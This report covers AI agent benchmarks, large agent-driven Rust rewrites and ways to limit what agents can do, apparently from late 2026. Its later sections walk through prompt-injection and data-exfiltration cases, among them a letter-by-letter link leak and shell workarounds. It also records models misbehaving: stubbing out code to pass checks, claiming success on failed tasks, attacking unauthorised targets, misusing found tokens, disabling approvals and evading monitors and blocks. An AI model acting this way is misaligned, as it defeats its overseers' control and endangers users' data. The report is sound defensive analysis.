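*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presents a test built mostly from past freelance jobs. Researchers from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI recruited 358 freelancers on the marketplace Upwork and bought samples of their work. The final set has 240 projects in 23 categories, including architecture, game development, product design and data analysis. Each project consists of a written brief, the files needed for the job, and the professional's delivered work. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, though a few took more than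 100 hours.

For each project, three people compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the percentage of projects on which the AI did at least as well as the professional. Mazeika and colleagues considered detailed checklists, but found that work could satisfy a checklist and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design.

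Manus, a general-purpose agent, did best of the six agents tested in October 2025, completing 2.5 per cent of the projects. These were mostly cheaper projects, and together they made up 1.2 per cent of the total value ($1,720 of $143,991). In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 completed 41.3 per cent.

| Published | Model or agent | Automation rate (%) | Equivalent projects out of 240 |
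|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | GPT-5 | 1.7 | 4 |
| October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.1 | 5 |
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5 | 6 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9 | 43 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8 | 50 |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3 | 51 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3 | 99 |

Part of the rise may come from better harnesses, because the benchmark doesn't prescribe one. GPT-5 completed about four projects when it worked from a command line and two when it operated a screen, though with numbers that small the difference could easily be chance.

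Judging the work has probably become harder too. In 2025 the judges agreed with each other 94.4 per cent of the time, but agreement was easy because nearly all the AI's work failed. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as the work became more complex.

The index captures the client's standard of quality well, but it removes most of the uncertainty about the goal. The freelancers supplied a brief and files they knew were sufficient, because they had used them to do the job. The researchers also left out projects that involve talking to the client, working in a team or waiting for results, as in search-engine marketing. They excluded back-end development because judges couldn't easily assess it in a web viewer. So Fable 5.2 may not be able to do 41 per cent of all remote work.

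### Which projects fail

The most detailed evidence on failures comes from the 2025 agents. Across roughly 400 evaluations, judges found poor quality in 45.6 per cent of the deliverables, missing parts in 35.7 per cent, corrupt or unusable files in 17.6 per cent and inconsistencies in 14.8 per cent. Some deliverables had more than one problem. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client asked for eight minutes. Others drew floor plans that didn't match the client's sketches, or a house that looked different from one view to the next.

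The agents' few successes were mostly in audio editing, images for adverts and logos, written reports, and code for interactive charts. They did badly on architecture, games and websites, where they needed to look at the result or try it out. Mazeika and colleagues attribute many of the failures to the agents' inability to check and correct their own work.

Fable 5.2 still failed about 141 of the 240 projects. Anthropic's table gives only the total, so it doesn't show whether the mix of failures changed. Corrupt files and truncated videos are probably rarer, since an agent that can run code can open a file and measure its length. It's harder to use code to check whether a game's graphics look professional. But Anthropic recommends Fable 5.2 for three-dimensional design and animation, so some of the improvement may have come in areas where the 2025 agents were weakest.

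### Two programs rewritten in Rust

The best-documented large jobs that agents have finished are in software. In two of them, engineers used agents to translate a big program into Rust, a language whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that make programs crash.

The first program was Bun, which runs and packages JavaScript code. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun's creator moved it from Zig to Rust, using a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the work. Anthropic has owned Bun since December 2025. The second program was the harness that manages tools and model calls for GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot. An engineer at Microsoft, GitHub's parent company, led its move to Rust and described the project that September in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026).

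| | Bun | Copilot runtime |
|---|---|---|
| Original language | Zig | TypeScript |
| Size | 535,496 lines of Zig | more than 800,000 lines of Rust |
| Time taken | 11 days in May 2026 | about 14.5 weeks |
| Cost of running the models | about $165,000 | about $120,000 |
| Leader's estimate without AI | three engineers for about a year | a whole team for one or two years |

Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude working out how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote up the results as a guide. After a trial on three files, copies of Claude translated all 1,448. One copy wrote each piece, two more looked for reasons the change might be wrong without seeing the reasoning behind it, and another applied the corrections. At the peak, 64 copies were working at once.

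None of the code worked at first. Once the agents had untangled the dependencies between its parts, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which they divided among themselves. Then they ran Bun's tests and fixed whatever failed. In two days, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23.

Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching the output and changing the agents' instructions when something went wrong. Early on, agents sharing a copy of the project used Git commands that interfered with each other's work, so Sumner banned those commands. Later, some agents removed compiler errors by replacing functions with empty stand-ins. Sumner then told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. Sumner read much of the new code alongside the old, but relied mainly on the tests and on checking that the reviewing agents were catching real errors.

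GitHub's project took longer partly because the team replaced the old program piece by piece while continuing to improve it. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports 128 sets of changes, with automated tests and human review. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that the team shipped 135 releases during the project and that Toub's own share of the work took roughly three weeks. For one component, Toub had 15 agent sessions working on separate branches of the code (Downie, *Making the migration affordable*, 2026).

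GitHub promoted the migration of its Copilot runtime to Rust as the work of one engineer and a team of agents. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, calls that true only in a narrow sense, because colleagues reviewed the work and built the connections that let other programs use the new runtime. Jovanović adds that no human read all 800,000 lines of code.

Both leaders work for companies that sell these tools, and neither project had a comparison team working without AI, so their estimates of the time saved are educated guesses. But some outside evidence suggests that the new Bun is in use. Willison found an unreleased version of Bun in his own copy of Claude Code, along with the names of 563 Rust files.

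### An old program as the specification

Rewriting an existing program suits agents unusually well because the new version should do what the old one did, so most of the questions a client would otherwise have to answer are already settled. Bun's tests are written in TypeScript and don't depend on the language Bun itself is written in, so the same tests could check both versions. On Linux, 60,624 tests included nearly 1.4 million individual checks. According to Bun, nobody skipped or deleted a test to make the new version pass.

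The tests also gave each agent a specific failure to fix and a way to check its fix, and many agents could work on different failures at the same time. Having the tests gave Sumner's agents an advantage over models taking coding benchmarks such as SWE-bench, which usually hide the deciding tests, and over a freelancer designing a logo, who has no comparable tests.

Models have completed other long tasks whose outcome a program or tester can confirm. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the models formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had compromised its hardest simulated company network, unaided, in every completed run. Safeguards were off, there were no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra starting access.

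The new Bun passed every test but still behaved differently from the old one. Users and developers found 19 regressions, things that had worked before and no longer did, and the team has fixed them all. In one, the agents translated a safety check into a Rust command that looks almost the same. Zig runs the code inside such a check in every version of a program, but Rust drops it from the version that users receive. The check contained a call that the program needed, so a feature that updates web pages during development broke for some users. In another, an agent left in a placeholder number that reduced the maximum number of long filenames from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some projects reached the limit. The new version also fixes 128 bugs in the old one.

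Engineer's Codex also argues that, in rewrites generally, agents miss the old system's hidden behaviour. New products are even harder, because there is no old version to compare them with and people often discover what they want by trying things. The two rewrites are therefore good evidence that agents can do a very large amount of well-specified work, but weak evidence that they can decide what to build.

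### Protein designs and the laboratory

Software can't check everything that a model designs. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its general-purpose models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code, work that researchers usually give to specialised biology models. The proteins were meant to bind, or stick, to a chosen target molecule, as many drugs do. A laboratory had to make the proteins and test whether they bound to anything.

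In those tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed evidence of binding across five targets. Specialised models helped supply the sequences and choose the candidates, so the results weren't due to GPT-6.2 alone. About 11 per cent of the designs bound to their targets, according to a UA.News summary of reporting by *Nature*.

An 11 per cent success rate would be hopeless for expense claims, but it can be useful in a laboratory that tests many designs together. If each of 20 designs had an independent 11 per cent chance of binding, the chance of at least one success would be

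1 − 0.89²⁰ ≈ 90 per cent

Real successes probably cluster on the easier targets, so the chance of success would be lower for a hard one. Binding is also only an early step towards a drug, which must be safe and work in the body.

### Why few companies report an effect on profit

These achievements haven't produced a matching change in company accounts. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, 37 per cent of companies reported some effect of AI on their operating profit, the same share as before. The figure counts companies, so it wouldn't rise if the effect grew only at companies that already had one. It also predates the release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.2, so it can't reflect their effects.

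Unreliable work is one plausible reason for the lack of change. Fable 5.2 fails more than half of the freelance projects, and the best model on AutomationBench leaves almost half of its office tasks unfinished or wrong. A company that can't predict which tasks will fail has to keep someone available to do them. This explanation should weaken as models improve, and the rise from 2.5 to 41.3 per cent suggests that it is already weakening.

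The cost of checking matters separately, because even a correct result saves little if someone needs all day to confirm it. Suppose a job takes a person H hours, the AI does it acceptably with probability p, and checking takes c hours. If the AI fails, the person does the whole job. Ignoring the AI's fee, the company saves time only if

c + (1 − p)H < H, or c < pH

The median job in the Remote Labor Index took a professional 11.5 hours. For a job of that length, an agent that succeeds 2.5 per cent of the time is worth using only if checking its work takes less than about 17 minutes. If the agent succeeds 41.3 per cent of the time, the limit is about 4.7 hours. The index's judges took 11.4 minutes on average, but they could compare the AI's work with a professional's finished version, which a client wouldn't have. Both limits also apply only if the checker catches every mistake.

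So checking the 2025 agents' work could have cancelled out most of their benefit on such projects, but this is less likely with Fable 5.2. Checking remains a serious obstacle where errors are hard to see. In AutomationBench's April tests, leading models reported success on most of the tasks they had failed, so a company couldn't rely on the models' reports. In the two Rust projects, checking stayed manageable mainly because software did most of it.

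The evidence that integration holds companies back is less direct. Freelancers packaged every file that an agent needed for the Remote Labor Index, and Sumner and Toub had full access to the code they were changing. Most companies, by contrast, keep information in many accounts and programs with different permissions, and the developers of the Model Context Protocol report that authorisation takes most of the time spent building connections. Even at GitHub, colleagues had to make the new code work with other languages and the team's build process. None of this evidence measures how much profit companies lose to poor integration.

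The evidence for slow adoption is firmer. In December 2026, *Fortune* reported Census Bureau figures showing that a quarter of US businesses used AI, including more than 60 per cent of computing and publishing firms. Gallup found that 16 per cent of US employees used AI at work every day in the third quarter of 2026. The Census share is lower than McKinsey's 37 per cent for seeing an effect on profit, even though using AI is much easier than profiting from it, so the two surveys must cover quite different companies. The other obstacles could also be slowing adoption, since a manager who has watched an agent fail has a good reason to wait.

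Some useful work may not raise profits soon, if at all. Sumner writes that without AI the team would never have rewritten Bun and would have kept fixing its bugs one by one, so the project didn't save three engineers' salaries. Bun's owner paid for the models and got a program that crashes less, a benefit that doesn't appear directly in a profit figure.

Surveys in 2027 should help distinguish between these explanations. If unreliable models were the main obstacle, more companies should report an effect on profit soon after adopting the models of late 2026. If integration was, the increase should come later, and mostly at companies that have connected their records and built ways to check the work.

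## Limiting what a knowledgeable model can do

A company that can't check all of a model's work can restrict the model's actions. This is also easier than restricting its knowledge, because a developer can switch off a tool in a minute but has no reliable way to remove a subject from a model's parameters.

A model's scope of knowledge covers everything it can draw on when it generates text, both its parameters and the contents of its context window. Its scope of action covers the changes that other software will make outside the conversation in response to that text.

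Suppose the passenger from Barcelona has pasted the booking confirmation into the chat. The model then has the compensation rules and the flight details, and it could work under any of four levels of permission. Each level includes the ones listed before it.

| Permission | What the model can do about the claim | What a mistake could cause |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | Explain that the airline owes €400 and write a letter in the chat | The passenger believes something false |
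| Read | Search the mailbox for a schedule change | The letter relies on the wrong email |
| Draft | Save the letter in the drafts folder | The passenger overlooks an error and sends it |
| Submit | Send the letter or file the web form | The airline receives a false claim, or a stranger receives private details |

The model knows the law equally well at every level. But reading the mailbox adds to what it knows about the passenger.

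### The argument from limited tools

The case for limiting tools instead of knowledge rests on two premises:

1. Knowledge changes nothing outside the conversation until someone or something acts on it.
2. Each tool permits a known set of actions.

If both are true, limiting a model's tools limits its effects, however much the model knows. This holds even for a malicious or careless model, which can't send an email if the harness has no function for sending one. A model whose only tool is `get_flight_arrival` can look up arrival times, and its knowledge of chemistry or hacking gives it no other way to act.

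### Advice that people follow

A chat-only model still affects the world when people act on its answers. If it wrongly measures the flight from city centre to city centre, the passenger asks for €250 in compensation instead of €400. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report on how developers could organise very capable AI safely, Drexler (2019) likewise argues that "oracles", systems that only answer questions, inevitably affect the world through their clients' actions.

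The premise about knowledge still holds despite this objection, because it allows for "someone" to act. But the conclusion has to be narrower, namely that limiting tools limits what a model can bring about without a person's help. A person can refuse bad advice, but one who follows it usually has far wider permissions than any developer would give the model. The passenger, for example, can email anyone and log in to a bank.

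Drexler argues that the danger depends partly on what developers train an adviser to achieve. Let p be the probability that the client follows the advice, V the value of the outcome if they do, and V₀ the value if they don't. An adviser trained to produce good outcomes maximises

pV + (1 − p)V₀

When V is larger than V₀, the adviser can raise this total by improving the advice, which increases V, or by making the advice harder to resist, which increases p. If developers score only V, being more persuasive does not raise the adviser's score. Drexler doubts that competition will favour this approach, since the most popular advisers may be the most seductive ones.

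Some answers are dangerous because of what a reader could do with them, so developers have to limit the answers themselves. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra refused at launch to write proof-of-concept exploits, which are programs that demonstrate a security flaw by using it. Taking away the model's tools would not have prevented this risk, because a user could have copied an exploit from the chat and run it.

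### Tools whose actions nobody can list

The premise about tools holds for `get_flight_arrival` but not for a shell, which will run any program the model writes. A developer can state which files and networks the shell can reach, but can't list everything the model might do with them. A browser has the same problem once the passenger has logged in to a few accounts, because a model that can click through a form to file a claim can also click to cancel a booking.

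Blocking a model from using one tool may not stop it from doing the same thing with another. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, a collection of notes on attacks against AI agents, describes a 2025 demonstration in Google's coding tool Antigravity. Gemini couldn't open a file of secret keys with the file-reading functions, so it printed the contents through the shell. In the AutoformBench experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol used a similar but harmless workaround when it rebuilt a missing build command.

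Tools that are harmless on their own can also be harmful in combination. Suppose one tool only searches the passenger's mailbox and another only opens web pages. To open a page, the software sends the page's address to whoever runs the site, and an address can contain extra text. If the model requests an address that ends with the booking reference, whoever runs the site learns the reference. OpenAI acknowledged that limiting ChatGPT's 2023 browser to fetching pages reduced some risks but did not eliminate them.

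Checking tools one at a time isn't enough. Two tools together permit more than the actions each permits alone, because the output of one can become the input of the other. An assistant with 50 tools has 1,225 pairs to check, and longer sequences add more combinations.

Developers get a firmer limit on a shell or browser by restricting what the tool can reach, for example by running it in a sandbox without network access.

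### Bounded services and least privilege

Drexler proposed building advanced AI as a collection of services, each with a bounded task, instead of as one agent with broad goals. Developers would limit a service's purpose, scope of action, resources and permitted side effects. Software for self-driving cars, for example, drives particular cars, usually on particular streets.

Such a service can still know a great deal. Drexler's main example is machine translation, which improves with knowledge of chemistry, sport, history and human motives. However much the system knows, it only turns one piece of text into another. Drexler judged in a later review, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, that this picture of AI development fitted reality "quite well", although language models were very different from anything in the original forecast.

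Language models also expose a weakness in the translation example. A chat-only model turns text into text too, but once a harness runs some of its output as commands, the same model can delete files. The limit on what the model can do depends on how other software uses the output, and a programmer can remove that limit with a few lines of code.

Computer security has a more general rule for drawing such boundaries, called the principle of least privilege. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) says that every program and user should have only the privileges needed to complete the job. This limits the damage from an accident or error, and it gives investigators fewer programs to examine when someone misuses a privilege.

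In one of their examples, an airline's reservation agents can book or cancel a seat for any passenger they can name, while boarding agents can also print the full passenger list for a flight. The airline might withhold the list from reservation agents so that a police request for it goes to the right level of management.

Saltzer and Schroeder also advise designers to list what each program may do and refuse everything else. If the list is too short, the program fails to do its job and someone soon notices. If designers list only what is forbidden and forget something, the gap may go unnoticed for years. Under this rule, the passenger would name the folders the assistant may read instead of the ones it may not.

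The usual objection to narrow permissions is that they make an assistant less useful, and OpenAI conceded this when it kept its 2023 code interpreter offline. It's also hard to tell in advance the minimum access a task needs. In the OSWorld 2.0 expense claim, the need for the bank records and an old expense report becomes clear only after the agent has started. A system can let the agent request more access as it works, as the Model Context Protocol does, but each request interrupts someone. Saltzer and Schroeder were aware of this problem and list ease of use among their principles, because people make mistakes with protections that don't match their own idea of what they want to protect.

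### Prompt injection

Narrow permissions are more valuable when a stranger can influence the model's next action. The harness puts the developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of any email or web page into the same context window, and the model processes it all as one sequence of tokens. Developers train models to give some text priority, but nothing guarantees that a model won't follow instructions in an email. In a prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in text the model is likely to read, and the model follows them.

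Before OpenAI released its first plugins, its testers found that plugins without safeguards could carry out prompt injections and send fraudulent emails. OpenAI reported this in March 2023 and gave developers a similar warning when it launched function calling that June.

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, explains when an attacker can use this to steal data. The agent must have access to private data, read text in which the attacker can place instructions, and have a way to send information out. Removing any one condition prevents the theft. A mailbox meets the first two, because it holds private messages and anyone can send the passenger an email.

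Willison thinks outgoing channels are the easiest of the three to restrict without making the assistant much less useful. But they are hard to find. Loading an image or offering the user a link to click can be enough to send data out. In 2026 Ayush Paul found a channel in Claude's page reader, which Anthropic had designed with this risk in mind. The reader rejected addresses that Claude made up, so Claude couldn't put private data into one, but the reader accepted links on pages it had already opened. Paul built a site with a link for each letter and told Claude to identify its user by following the links that spelled out the name. The pages Claude opened revealed the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since stopped the reader from following links on pages it has fetched.

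Besides stealing data, an injected instruction could delete a calendar or redirect a payment, neither of which requires sending data to the attacker. Willison notes that a later guideline, the Agents Rule of Two, covers these cases by adding "changing state" to the properties that developers should consider.

Models have become much better at resisting these attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test by the security company Gray Swan, which used 1,810 attacks from its public contests on agents that write code, call tools or operate a screen. Given 15 attempts per scenario, attackers succeeded 8.5 per cent of the time against Astra and 27.0 per cent against GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had the same chance p of succeeding, then for Astra

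1 − (1 − p)¹⁵ = 0.085, so p ≈ 0.6 per cent

The same calculation gives about 2.1 per cent for Sol. The attacks predate Astra's release, so attackers who adapt to the new model might do better.

Other tests found no successful attacks. OpenAI sent 16,600 malicious emails to dots, its always-on agents that run on Astra, and none achieved its aim. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, all 720 attempts against three Claude models in the company's coding agent failed. Those attempts came from only 72 scenarios, and Willison wants more independent confirmation. He points out that a defense that rarely fails still offers little security against someone who can keep trying until an attack works.

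### Overreach without an attacker

A model can also exceed its permissions while trying to finish its user's task. OpenAI published results from two tests of this with Astra's launch in September 2026. The figures are percentages, and lower is better.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe computer use | 22.0 | 2.4 |
| Unsafe computer use, with Auto-review | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| Attacking an unauthorised target | 48.2 | 0.0 |

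The computer-use test consists of tasks that OpenAI selected because they tend to provoke misbehaviour, so the rates don't apply to ordinary use. The 22.0 and 2.4 per cent results come from a generic harness without the protections that customers normally get. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 9.5 per cent in the same harness. One of the missing protections is Auto-review, which uses a second model to check certain commands before they run and block any it classifies as unsafe. Astra without Auto-review did better than Sol with it, so the newer model's own behaviour made more difference here than the extra check.

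The unauthorised-target test uses the hardest problems in ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which the model has to break into a program and retrieve a secret string, the flag. OpenAI put a second copy of the flag in a nearby service that was easier to break into but that the model had no permission to attack. Sol and Astra both ran without OpenAI's usual cybersecurity safeguards. Sol tried to get the second copy in 55.4 per cent of attempts according to the system card, and in 59.6 per cent in a version of the test updated later that month. Astra never tried, although it solved the assigned problem only 1.3 per cent of the time.

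OpenAI built the test after an incident involving Hugging Face, in which earlier models seriously overstepped their permitted limits while working on difficult ExploitGym problems. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, later testing suggested that the production safeguards of the time would have prevented the incident. OpenAI says it didn't train Astra on traps like this one, though it did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks.

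Astra's result of zero doesn't hold in every situation. The UK AI Security Institute put the model in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to be on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, for example by creating fake identities to get malicious code into an open-source project. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet access, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the exercise might be simulated, so it's unclear how it would act on a real network. Clear instructions evidently help a great deal, but they still depend on the model following them.

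OpenAI also tested the models on more ordinary work, taking 54,218 past tasks from its employees' use of Codex and having each model generate the next turn with simulated tool responses. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's turns and 73 of Sol's. In one flagged turn, an employee had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra found a secret token in a running service's settings and used it to read Slack messages as that service. In another, Astra set up an hourly helper to repair failing code checks, gave it every available permission in the company's chat, code and task systems, and turned off approval for individual actions.

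### Permissions, confirmations, undo and automatic review

Developers have several ways to keep a model within bounds, and each fails in different circumstances:

| Control | Prevents | Costs | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoped permissions | Actions outside the scope, whatever text the model generates | Setup time, and tasks that turn out to need more access | Harmful actions within the scope |
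| Confirmations | Actions that the user recognises as wrong | The user's time and attention | Actions the user approves out of habit, or is never asked about |
| Reversible actions | Permanent loss from bad edits and deletions | Storage, and a delay before changes become final | Leaked data, and mistakes that nobody notices in time |
| Automatic review | Actions that a second model recognises as unsafe | Computing, and interruptions to legitimate work | Harm that the reviewer can't see or misjudges |

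Scoped permissions are the only one of these that doesn't rely on a person or a model judging correctly during the task. They still fail if the model can get hold of a more powerful key, as it could with the Slack token. Models may also try to bypass restrictions. When OpenAI tested models' responses to obstacles such as "access denied" errors, Sol tried to get around them in 64 per cent of runs and Astra in 19 per cent, mostly in low-stakes situations. The service that holds the data therefore has to enforce the limit itself.

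It also helps to withdraw permissions when a task ends. In OpenAI's tests of dots, the agents worked through a series of related tasks whose boundaries often changed without notice. The share of runs with a moderate violation, such as carrying information from one task to an unrelated one, rose from 8.6 to 19.7 per cent when the number of intervening tasks increased from five to ten. When a permission changed explicitly during a single task, dots adapted correctly in all 17 cases.

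OpenAI gives its agents a written policy on when to stop and ask the user for confirmation. In a set of workplace tasks designed to provoke mistakes, the policy cut Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0 to 7.4 per cent. It had less effect on data leaks, which fell from 14.1 to 8.8 per cent for Sol and stayed at about 4.5 per cent for Astra. A model can easily recognise that it should ask before making a purchase, but it has no reason to ask if it doesn't realise it's disclosing something private.

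A permission request also works only if the user reads it. Anthropic recruited 1,053 paid developers and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent refused it. Anthropic's automatic alternative, auto mode, would have blocked 89 per cent of the commands. If equally inattentive people reviewed the remaining 11 per cent, they would stop only about another 1.5 per cent of the total (0.11 × 0.136), though people might pay more attention if asked less often.

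If a model's actions are reversible, it can work without interruption and people can still correct its mistakes. Saving a draft, moving a file to the trash and recording code changes in Git all make actions easier to reverse. The history of changes has to be stored where the model can't edit it. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that a clever attacker can undo the damage in a computer system along with the records of tampering, and a model with access to a shell might erase such records by accident. Reversing an action also doesn't help once information has been disclosed. For example, deleting a leaked key from a website doesn't remove it from the computers of people who have copied it.

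Automatic review can check far more actions than a person can. But OpenAI warns that its safety checks sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work. In ChatGPT the user may be able to review the action and continue, while a task running through the API stops. A reviewer that sees only the command can also miss harm that isn't visible in it. Willison gives the example of installation instructions that tell an agent to download a package with an innocent name, which steals data when it runs.

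In a test that began just after Auto-review had blocked an action, Sol tried to get around the decision in 5 per cent of runs, mostly by repeating a similar command, and Astra never did. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that the company now monitors all its customers' tool use with Astra. But Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage, so the company regards monitoring as a backup to the model's good behaviour.

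For the compensation claim, the passenger could let the assistant read the airline's emails and save a draft, but not send anything. The passenger would then check the recipient, the flight and the amount before deciding whether to send it. A claims agency that files thousands of letters a week couldn't check each one that carefully. It could instead give its agent a function that sends letters only to airlines' official addresses and rejects any amount other than €250, €400 or €600, and have staff check a sample. That function would still send a claim for a flight that arrived on time if the agent had misread the arrival time.
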